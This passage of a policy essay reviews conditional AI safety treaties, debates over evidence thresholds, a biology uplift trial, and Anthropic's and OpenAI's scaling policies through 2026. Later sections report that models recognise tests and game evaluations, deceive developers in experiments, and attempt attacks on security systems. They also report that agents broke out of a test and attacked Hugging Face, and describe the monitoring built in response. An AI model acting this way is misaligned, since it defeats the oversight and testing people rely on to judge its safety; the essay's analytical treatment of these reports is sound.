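Evidence is therefore needed at two stages. Visible harm might persuade states to sign the treaty, and a finding by the institutes would later trigger a pause. If the public responds only to harm, getting states to sign is the bigger obstacle, because the treaty would not be in place when a test gave its first warning. Luca Righetti, whose work the paper reviews, offers a partial solution: designing tests that would convince policymakers and the public without anyone getting hurt. The laboratory trial with volunteers described earlier might be more convincing than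 a biology quiz.

Barten seems to have chosen the condition mainly because he thought governments might accept it. In 2023, he and Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, together called for an outright pause. In an undated comment, apparently from early 2026, Barten wrote that the Observatory would "happily sign up" for an unconditional pause. This doesn't make the treaty's design worse, but a government that dislikes pauses may notice that he would prefer a stricter version.

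### Could the institutes do the job?

In 2025, the institutes could not have carried out the treaty. Developers let them test models voluntarily, and the British institute's founding paper says that it is not a regulator. The British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they could not have stopped either model. Scholefield and colleagues could still point to these tests, which showed that public bodies in two countries can examine a private company's model and share the results.

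The treaty would supply the missing legal authority, since each state would have to enforce the pause and ensure access. Access across borders is harder. According to research that the paper cites, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. The American institute would then judge American models, a Chinese body would judge Chinese ones, and each would have to accept the other's verdict.

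A public institute is independent of the companies, as Barten argued in TIME, but not of its government. A government that believed it was in a race might press its testers to find a risk acceptable. The pressure would be strongest for military models, where the same state would be developer, judge and enforcer. Inspections by an international body would help detect undeclared training runs, but they could not show a rival whether an institute had judged a declared run honestly.

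### Persuading the United States and China

Scholefield and colleagues accept that the treaty would be ineffective without both countries. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *New AI safety treaty paper out* doubted that leading states would give up their advantage, and compared the problem to getting large polluters to accept carbon limits. The commenter also pointed out that the United States had seemed less willing to cooperate after the Paris summit of February 2025 than at earlier meetings.

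Barten argued in the TIME article that the treaty would partly enforce itself. Once the most powerful countries had signed, each would have an interest in checking the others and in making sure that nobody built uncontrollable AI elsewhere. This may explain why signatories would stay in the treaty, but it is a weaker reason for countries to join. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining. They cite research suggesting that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement. Under the scheme by Trager and others, for example, countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

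Trade could persuade smaller countries to join once the United States and China had. It is less likely to bring in either of those two, since few countries could afford to shut them out of their markets. The Observatory tried another approach in May 2025, just after the two governments had agreed to large temporary tariff cuts. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, which it republished from the South China Morning Post, argued that if the two countries could cooperate on trade, they should try to cooperate on AI as well.

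Even a signed treaty could fail in practice. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on China's role in such agreements, argues that studies of how China regulates other sectors give many reasons to expect treaty mechanisms to fail in China. It adds that experts on China's AI rules rarely help design treaties. A treaty could also fail in the United States, where a president hostile to it could withhold resources from the institute that is supposed to trigger it.

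Other researchers in the paper's review think any such treaty is infeasible for now and recommend strengthening voluntary standards and existing bodies. A framework convention would fall between these positions. States would first sign broad principles and create institutions, then negotiate precise duties in later protocols, as under the United Nations climate convention. States might find this easier to join, but they could then stay at the first stage for years, with an institution but no agreed response to danger.

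Barten had also hoped for help from Trump, who had expressed concern about AI, and from people around him such as Elon Musk. He wrote that a Trump government might be "exactly what is needed" to get China to accept and enforce a treaty. The administration later rejected global governance of AI altogether.

### How a pause would end

Neither the article nor the paper says how development would resume. Presumably a developer could fix the problem and return with a better safety case, because it would only have to convince the institutes that the risk is no longer unacceptable. But the provisions set no deadline for a new review and give the developer no right of appeal. They also don't cover what happens if a model passes in one country after an institute in another has stopped a similar one. By contrast, the prohibition proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, which the paper reviews, would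 last until adequate safety and control mechanisms were available.

Barten took his example of a tolerable risk from nuclear power, and experience with that industry suggests that the omission is serious. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Germany's moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. In the United States, building a nuclear plant remained legal, but regulators kept tightening the requirements and capacity has barely grown since 1990.

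The paper's version of the treaty is less exposed to this danger than the article's, because it pauses one model at a time. A developer whose model failed could still sell its older products and train smaller ones. But if the failure came from something common to all advanced models, such as an ability to deceive testers, the institutes would probably have to stop each of them in turn. The treaty would then amount to a general moratorium, with no provision for ending it.

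The treaty also says little about countries that refuse to sign. MIRI's *Summary* of a rival agreement, which would forbid superintelligence from the start, provides for sanctions and, if other methods fail, limited cyber and military operations against facilities building it. Scholefield and colleagues propose no such measures, which makes their treaty easier to support but leaves open how the signatories would prevent dangerous development elsewhere.

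### A small campaign with little support

The campaign began with very little money. On the day of the TIME article, Barten told potential donors that the Observatory had enough funding for about five months. Established existential-risk funders had given it only modest amounts. He expected the treaty paper to cost about $18,000. When it appeared four months later, the announcement again described the organisation as short of funds.

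In spring 2025, the Observatory promoted the idea through the paper, the article on trade talks and an episode of the London Futurists podcast, dated 9 May in Metacast's *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025). The paper thanks six people, several of whom wrote other treaty proposals, but the announcement says that they do not necessarily share its views. No government, AI company or major international organisation is known to have endorsed the treaty.

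In January 2026 the Observatory and PauseAI launched a website that tracks how AI models perform on nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, cyberattacks and the ability of a model to spread itself (Barten, 2026, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*). Such a tracker could help show when AI is getting too close to loss of control, provided that people agree on how control might be lost. *Solving the Right Problem*, a review of existing research by the Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, starts from the concern that they may not, because the field has no consolidated overview of the ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The enforcement study followed in July.

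Barten had blamed low public awareness for the failure of AI regulation. When he launched the treaty, he said, based on the Observatory's surveys, that about 15 per cent of Americans were aware of the danger of extinction from AI. The figure was 34 and then 55 per cent in the headlines of later posts on the subject. The surveys may be imprecise, but the rise is large, and support for the treaty did not visibly grow with it. People who have heard that AI might cause extinction do not necessarily believe it, and those who do may prefer a different remedy.

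Some of the campaigners closest to Barten prefer a ban. His TIME article named Andrea Miotti, now head of the campaign group ControlAI, among people thinking in similar directions, but Miotti (2026) calls for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. A treaty that allows development to continue until an institute objects has little appeal for people who already want a ban, and governments that want no limits have no reason to sign it.

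When someone remarked online that conditional regulation had found less support than direct regulation, Barten replied, "We campaigned a bit for a conditional treaty", and added that there seemed to be "no appetite for either". He agreed that the effort spent on evaluations should have gone elsewhere, and said the money would have done more good in raising awareness and lobbying. He thinks regulation depends much more on political support than on the quality of the tests. He may be right about getting a treaty signed, but his treaty would still need good tests, because the institutes would have to use them to justify every pause.

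## How much evidence is enough, 2025–2026

Barten's treaty would let safety institutes stop a model they judged too dangerous, and Karnofsky's commitments would make companies stop themselves. Both plans depend on how sure an institute or company must be before it acts. Researchers argued openly about this in 2025, and much of the argument was about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty.

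### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Countries had agreed at Bletchley to support this scientific assessment, which Bengio chaired, and 96 experts contributed to its first full edition. According to the report, AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, so policymakers will often have to weigh its benefits and risks without a large body of evidence. Acting early may lead to measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. After a sudden leap in capability, it may be too late to reduce the risk at all.

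The experts faced the dilemma themselves. After they finished writing on 5 December 2024, but before the report came out in January 2025, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3. It did much better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning, including one that Bengio had thought out of reach until recently. He added a note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. Nobody yet had evidence of what o3 could do outside the tests.

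According to Bengio, companies and governments were developing two kinds of rules that might make the dilemma less severe. Some rules trigger specific protections when new evidence of risk appears, while others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model. The experts did not choose between them, since they made no policy recommendations. They reported broad agreement that it would help to know which thresholds for triggering protections are sensible, so the field evidently had no accepted ones.

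*International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, came out in February 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the dilemma but dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities because they thought the dilemma was most acute where scientific understanding was most limited. They also added forecasts and scenarios up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress.

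Evidence of some dangers had grown by then. Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent had found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. But pre-release tests had become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so testers might miss a dangerous capability.

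This makes waiting less attractive than it looked in January 2025. In the original dilemma, a government that waits will at least know more later. But if models get better at recognising tests, that government could end up with more capable models and less trustworthy test results.

The second edition also suggests that it may be harder to get the leading countries to share an assessment. A US Commerce Department official sat on the first edition's advisory panel, but the second edition's list of countries that nominated panel members includes China and not the United States.

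### Should evidence come before rules?

Politicians cited a lack of evidence when they opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote when he vetoed the bill that the approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress argued in an open letter to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In February 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell) collected these and similar statements and argued against the reasoning behind them.

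They paid particular attention to an article published online in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers. Bommasani's group wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopted "highly committal" policies, presumably meaning ones that are costly or hard to reverse. The case for this standard is that a bad rule made when little was known can stay in force after people know more. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that by acting too early, governments can entrench measures that do not work.

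Casper and colleagues agree that policymakers need evidence. They object to the high standard because the existing evidence is a poor guide to the dangers. For example, companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them, but Microsoft never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that led to this. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, and openly offensive remarks about a group of people are easier to find in a model's answers than subtler biases.

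A record without accidents can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and those successes were one reason engineers neglected the warnings. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties it did not disclose.

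Casper and colleagues propose separating substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence and usually cost developers much less.

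They list 15 policies of this kind, including model registration, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five. Britain had adopted only one, by setting up its institute, although its government had chosen to measure before it regulated.

Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers advise them to be careful with internal messages about possible defects because opponents could use the messages in court, and companies have lost cases over such records. If the law required every developer to document risks, a company could no longer protect itself by not writing them down. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare one developer's records with another's, which should discourage perfunctory paperwork.

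They consider two objections. The first is that the policies would burden developers. They reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. The second is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. This second reply is convincing as long as policymakers read the evidence correctly. A government could overreact to an ambiguous test, so governments would need to agree beforehand on what a result means.

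The two groups are closer than they may appear. Bommasani and Stephen Casper each helped write both editions of the international report, and Casper's paper thanks Bommasani for discussions. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also help generate evidence. They wanted policymakers to look for ways to get evidence faster where experts disagree about certain risks. All 17 people who wrote the 2024 article also signed the new paper, along with three others, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment.

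*Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a press summary by Beckwith (2025), reports that the experts recognised that policy fields differ in what they accept as credible evidence. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy* describes the international report as a starting point and suggests that governments could go further by helping scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. The researchers whose priorities the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in August 2026 also asked policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that would generate evidence.

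Most of these people would therefore support making developers report more now. They are more likely to disagree about what to do if the evidence is still mixed after the reports come in. Bommasani's 2024 article required strong evidence before any highly committal policy, whereas Casper and colleagues think weak evidence is not necessarily a decisive reason to postpone one.

The 2024 article offered the start of an answer in the last of its four milestones, a blueprint of possible policy responses to different conditions in society. If the article had specified those conditions, the blueprint would have been close to a set of if-then commitments for governments. Casper and colleagues considered the milestones too vague for anyone to tell when they had been reached. The criticism is fair, because the hard part of such a blueprint is deciding which conditions should trigger a response.

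### Who has to prove what

Luca Righetti's 2024 essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* makes the same point as Karnofsky, that passing a simple test does not prove a model dangerous. Righetti imagines the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. British government testers had found that leading models answered hard biology questions about as well as doctoral students who could spend an hour on each and look things up. But someone who can answer such questions may not be able to fix an experiment that has gone wrong.

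The company could test that as well, as the start-up Future House had done. Future House found that models performed well below the level of a researcher with a doctorate. A result like this might reassure the company for a year. If its next model passed, sceptics could still object that a beginner would not know what to ask, or would contaminate the samples. Righetti worried that testers would keep making the tests a little harder, and that a truly dangerous model might arrive before they had a test that could convince a sceptic.

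Righetti therefore suggests starting from a result that nearly everyone would accept as a reason for costly measures. His example is a large randomised version of the laboratory trial with volunteers, in which people with and without AI mentors try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each participant gets $50,000 and a secure laboratory equipped like one in a garage. They have to find the method, buy the equipment and get past suppliers' checks on their own, which makes the trial more realistic than most of the tests on Karnofsky's ladder. If this trial proves impractical, Righetti still wants people to agree in advance on a test hard enough that a positive result would justify action.

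This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model. Righetti cites an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put the burden of proof on developers instead. According to Scholefield and colleagues, they want "affirmative evidence of safety", which they say is common practice in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions. They concede that nobody can do this, and suggest broader risk assessments could show whether risks stay below certain levels. In a later paper, Wasil and others give examples of evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, but acknowledge that the research is at an early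 stage.

The burden of proof matters most when a model has passed the easy tests and nobody has run the hard one. If the authorities have to prove danger, the developer may continue, and the public bears the risk that the model is dangerous. If the developer has to prove safety, it must stop, and people lose the benefits of a model that may be harmless. The burden also affects how soon anyone runs the hard test, because a developer has much more reason to pay for it quickly if it cannot sell the model without a good result.

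Neither arrangement works well if danger arrives without warning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many safety cases. The first is that if a model does not show a capability in tests, it probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that testers will see early signs of a dangerous capability before the capability itself. A model that recognises tests and holds back could undermine both.

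The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from autumn 2025, puts the heaviest burden of proof on developers. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, usually meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental work, to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus and public support. If scientists remained undecided, the ban would stay in place, whereas under an evidence-triggered rule development would continue.

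Such a ban could last a long time. In early 2025, some experts expected severe harm within a few years and others thought it was decades away, so a broad consensus on safety was not close. Even a perfect safety case would not end the ban without public agreement. Supporters may think this is right for a technology that could escape human control. But they would still need a test for which systems count as superintelligence or are close to it, and developers would have the same reasons to dispute the result.

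### A trial with 153 novices

Righetti later helped to run a trial similar to the one he had proposed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

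The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce virus particles that make cells glow green. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and had them choose materials from a list that included useless ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) managed all three of these core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference of one person that could easily be chance.

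The models seem to have helped with some parts of the work. In the group with AI, 68.8 per cent grew their cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

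Several things limited how much the models helped. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

This result could not justify binding limits on the models if an authority had to prove they were dangerous, because the researchers found no significant increase in the number of people who completed the core tasks. It would also not be enough for a developer that had to prove the models were safe. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. So few people did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and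 a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. They warn that the results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", since models, and people's skill in using them, will change.

The result also shows why a threshold needs a comparison group. In his essay, Righetti had wondered whether a 5 per cent success rate would be scary enough to warrant drastic action. About 5 per cent of participants with AI succeeded, but so did a slightly larger share of those without it. A rule based only on the success rate with AI might have led to restrictions on the models for something people could do with a search engine.

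Karnofsky's tripwire was a 10 per cent chance that a novice would succeed with a weapon. This trial was easier in some ways, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to join the steps into one project. Even if his figure applied directly, it would be unclear whether the group with AI had crossed it, because with four successes among 77 people the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent.

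The trial is still a good reason for more testing. A larger or longer trial, with newer models and better-trained participants, would narrow the range. The trial also gives policymakers a reason to be cautious about quiz scores, because the researchers chose these models partly for their high scores on biology tests. Several developers had meanwhile acted on weaker evidence, adding protections to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

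A trigger that needed a trial like this would also be slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the eight-week trial ended. The researchers published their results six months after it ended, when companies were already selling newer models.

### A worked case

A rough calculation with invented numbers can show how good a test has to be before it makes sense to wait for its result. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the next models will be dangerous. If they are, and no rules bind the developers, the harm will be 200 units. Binding rules cost 10 units and prevent all the harm. Preparation costs 2 units and includes a test, which gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of harmless models. The government imposes the binding rules whenever the test raises an alarm.

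| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bind developers now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait without preparing | 10% × 200 | 20 |
| Prepare, with a test that catches 80% of dangers | 2 + 1.7 + 4 | 7.7 |
| Prepare, with a test that catches 50% of dangers | 2 + 1.4 + 10 | 13.4 |

With the better test, there is an 8 per cent chance of a correct alarm and a 9 per cent chance of a false one. The government therefore has a 17 per cent chance of paying for the rules, which adds 1.7 to the expected cost. There is also a 2 per cent chance that the danger is real and the test misses it, which adds another 4.

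Preparing is better than imposing binding rules on developers now if the test catches more than about 68 per cent of dangers. If the only alternative is to wait without preparing, the test is worth having even if it catches just 16 per cent. The trial by Hong and colleagues would have had well under a 68 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and just over a 68 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

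The best choice also depends on how likely the government thinks the danger is. With the better test, preparing is the best choice if the probability of danger is between roughly 2 and 15 per cent. A government that puts it at 1 per cent should wait, and one that puts it at 30 per cent should bind developers now. People who agree on the harm, the costs and the quality of the test can therefore still want three different policies. This limits the claim that conditional rules can unite people who disagree about the danger.

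The calculation's most important omission is the delay between the alarm and the day the rules take effect. If a quarter of the harm happens in that time, the loss from preparing with the better test rises from 7.7 to 11.7, which is more than the loss from binding developers now. Preparing loses its advantage once the share of harm during the delay reaches about a seventh, or about 30 per cent with a perfect test. The figure of 7.7 therefore applies only to a government that can enforce its rules almost immediately. A government that has a testing laboratory but still has to pass a law, or find a way to inspect data centres, is in a much worse position.

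The calculation also assumes that early rules work perfectly. If rules written with little knowledge let through a tenth of the harm, while later rules prevent all of it, binding now costs 12, and a test that catches about 57 per cent of dangers is good enough to justify waiting. But if the possible harm were 2,000 instead of 200, the test would have to catch about 97 per cent of dangers, and people who fear extinction would put the harm much higher than 2,000.

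Nobody can directly measure how often a test catches a danger that has never occurred. Tests may also catch it least often in the most capable models, because those models are the most likely to notice they are being tested.

### Triggers that may already have been met

The calculation assumes that the government acts when the alarm sounds. In September 2025, the signatories of a public appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to commit to more than that. They wanted "clear and verifiable red lines" with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, according to *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a 2026 forum post that quotes the appeal. They wrote that AI systems had already shown deceptive and harmful behaviour, and that people were giving them more freedom to act. The scientists in Beijing had proposed red lines a year and a half earlier but set no enforcement date.

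One post expresses doubt that many plausible red lines will be left to enforce. Developers release a new capability and people then argue about definitions, whereas people had expected that everyone would notice the capability and something would change. Some earlier proposals would have forbidden AI systems to act independently online, or allowed it only under close supervision. Companies now sell agents that browse the web and run code, and some let users turn off the requests for approval. Researchers discussing whether leading models had crossed the red line on self-replication soon began to debate what should count as replication.

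Some people who worry about AI risk therefore want companies to act as though they had made the if-then commitments a careful person would have written in 2020. Such a person might have promised to pause if a model appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done this, or come close to it, in experiments. Where a case is arguable, supporters say that a system that looks potentially dangerous should be enough to trigger a pause. They want the pause to last until safety researchers agree on the right protections and companies have put them in place.

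The obvious weakness of this argument is that nobody made these promises, so anyone can now invent a commitment from 2020 that current models would break. People also knew less in 2020, and a sign that seemed alarming then may have proved a poor indicator of danger. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas.

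The argument is more useful for judging how people revise their triggers. If a company raises a threshold long before any of its models reach it, and explains what it has learned, outsiders have some reason to trust the change. If the company waits until a new model has reached the threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it has learned something or just wants to sell the model.

Karl von Wendt, whose earlier discussion of red lines the post mentions, replied that past failures do not prove such lines useless. He thinks red lines should be rules for developers, such as limits on computation or required safety tests. This would make some lines easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a developer ran a test without deciding whether the model is dangerous. The post's author responded that red lines help only if someone enforces them, and that every ignored line weakens the next.

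Another reader thought that AI advances too gradually for anyone to see a clear threshold. If so, any trigger will be somewhat arbitrary, and companies and governments will find it easiest to agree on one before they know whose model will reach it first.

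## Companies reach their own danger thresholds, 2025–2026

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its third safety level, which it had reserved for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic had not shown that the model was that dangerous, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI made a similar decision in July when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as "High" in biology.

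Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as High in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had promised to start work on protections as soon as a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

Both companies therefore treated their doubts as a reason for caution, as Karnofsky had recommended, and could do so without giving up their products. Anthropic relied partly on classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. In a later post on its policy, Anthropic (2026) described the cost of the third level's protections as reasonable.

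Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer call the risk low, but the results were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported did not settle the question. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it had added protections because it was unsure about the risk, so it had little evidence to show sceptics.

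Anthropic also changed its rules as its models improved. In October 2024, it replaced its sixfold safety buffer with informal estimates, a month after Karnofsky's primer had described the buffer. It thought the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise figure. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the third level's security standard, which no longer required protecting the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that dangerous use was more likely to come from many users with a jailbreak than from a few employees stealing the model. That is plausible, but the company made the change in the month it first had to meet the standard.

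### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version had included a promise to pause. Anthropic dropped this unconditional pledge on 24 February 2026, when it published a complete rewrite of the policy.

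Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further by making models secure even against well-resourced attackers, but says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations alone.

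Anthropic gave several reasons. The ambiguous tests had weakened the public case for action, and American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the protections it had expected to need might be impossible for one company to achieve, and it cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Its main argument was that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

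The company still promises to delay development in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

The strongest argument against the rewrite concerns these conditions. Karnofsky had suggested that a company might keep its promise to stop unless it had good reason to think a less careful rival was close behind, whereas under Anthropic's new rule the company continues unless it has good evidence about its rivals. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It would probably have no duty to delay in a close race, when pausing would be hardest.

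Anthropic can fairly reply that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because the company had left the protections for its fourth and fifth levels largely undefined. It could have kept the pledge by defining those protections in a way that was easy to satisfy, but it said it had rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's purpose. It also changed the policy before its models reached those levels, which is better than changing it afterwards.

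In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It would publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some circumstances it would have independent experts review a nearly complete version. Its models of February 2026 did not yet require that review. Like the Venice plan, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would require a developer to make a strong argument for safety and a third party to decide whether it was good enough. Anthropic was asking for stricter rules for everyone while loosening its own. By July it had revised the new policy four times, according to the changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

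### OpenAI rates Astra as critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level on its own scale, in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

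After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this was the company's first "critical" rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of attack skills. Because Astra might have seen the test material in training, the company built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Experts also found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI said that Astra's protections were sufficient and that it would release the model soon.

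The framework of April 2025 had set out what should happen at this level, though only briefly.

| What OpenAI wrote in the framework | What it did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it had specified protections that would meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls, and continued some work that did |
| It expected to update the framework before any model became Critical | Announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, and rated Astra under the existing one |
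| Sufficiently reduce the risk during development | Isolated its test systems, monitored Astra's actions and held back some large training runs |
| Sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Strengthened refusals and monitoring, limited access to the advanced cyber tools, and judged this sufficient |

The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* the right protections. OpenAI could argue that it did this on 7 August, when it listed stricter controls and stopped any work that fell short of them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework requires OpenAI to "slow down development" until the right safeguards are in place. The framework itself uses the stronger word "halt".

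On that reading, though, the promise to halt means very little, because a company can write its own standard in a day and carry on. The framework also called for a measure of each protection and a minimum level for it to reach. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not say what percentage would have been too low, and left further detail to the document it would publish at launch. A critic had already noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not specified its responses at the Critical level.

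OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting it when Astra arrived, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may be stricter, since OpenAI said it needed a broader approach, but the company did not settle the new standard before it had a finished model to sell.

OpenAI took substantial precautions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that monitors models' actions and, where available, their reasoning. Staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about a fifth to the computation that the monitored models use. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack nearby security systems instead of doing their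 assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual protections, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, although a model that recognised it was being tested would get the same score.

OpenAI therefore seems to have followed the purpose of its framework more closely than its wording. But no one outside the company had to agree with its decisions. An internal group advises on whether protections are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

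### Written triggers and real incidents

Astra was not the only reason OpenAI slowed down. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. OpenAI's response included several pauses, with different causes:

- **Immediately after the July incident,** it stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The incident caused this pause.
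- **For two weeks,** it paused a type of training on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August it gave both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Its September post describes this pause only as a response to the incident.
- **From 7 August,** it paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls. The written threshold caused this one.
- **Until 28 August,** it held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI connected the delay to both developments, and resumed once it had put new security requirements in place.

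The framework did not require a pause after an incident. If OpenAI found evidence that its protections were not working as expected, it had promised only to check the information and review the protections. The framework's thresholds measured models' capabilities, whereas the July incident, which did not involve Astra, showed what models might do without permission.

Fortune (2026) reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated their incidents, partly under pressure from employees, and that both were also working on more powerful models. A capability threshold does not seem to have caused Anthropic's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

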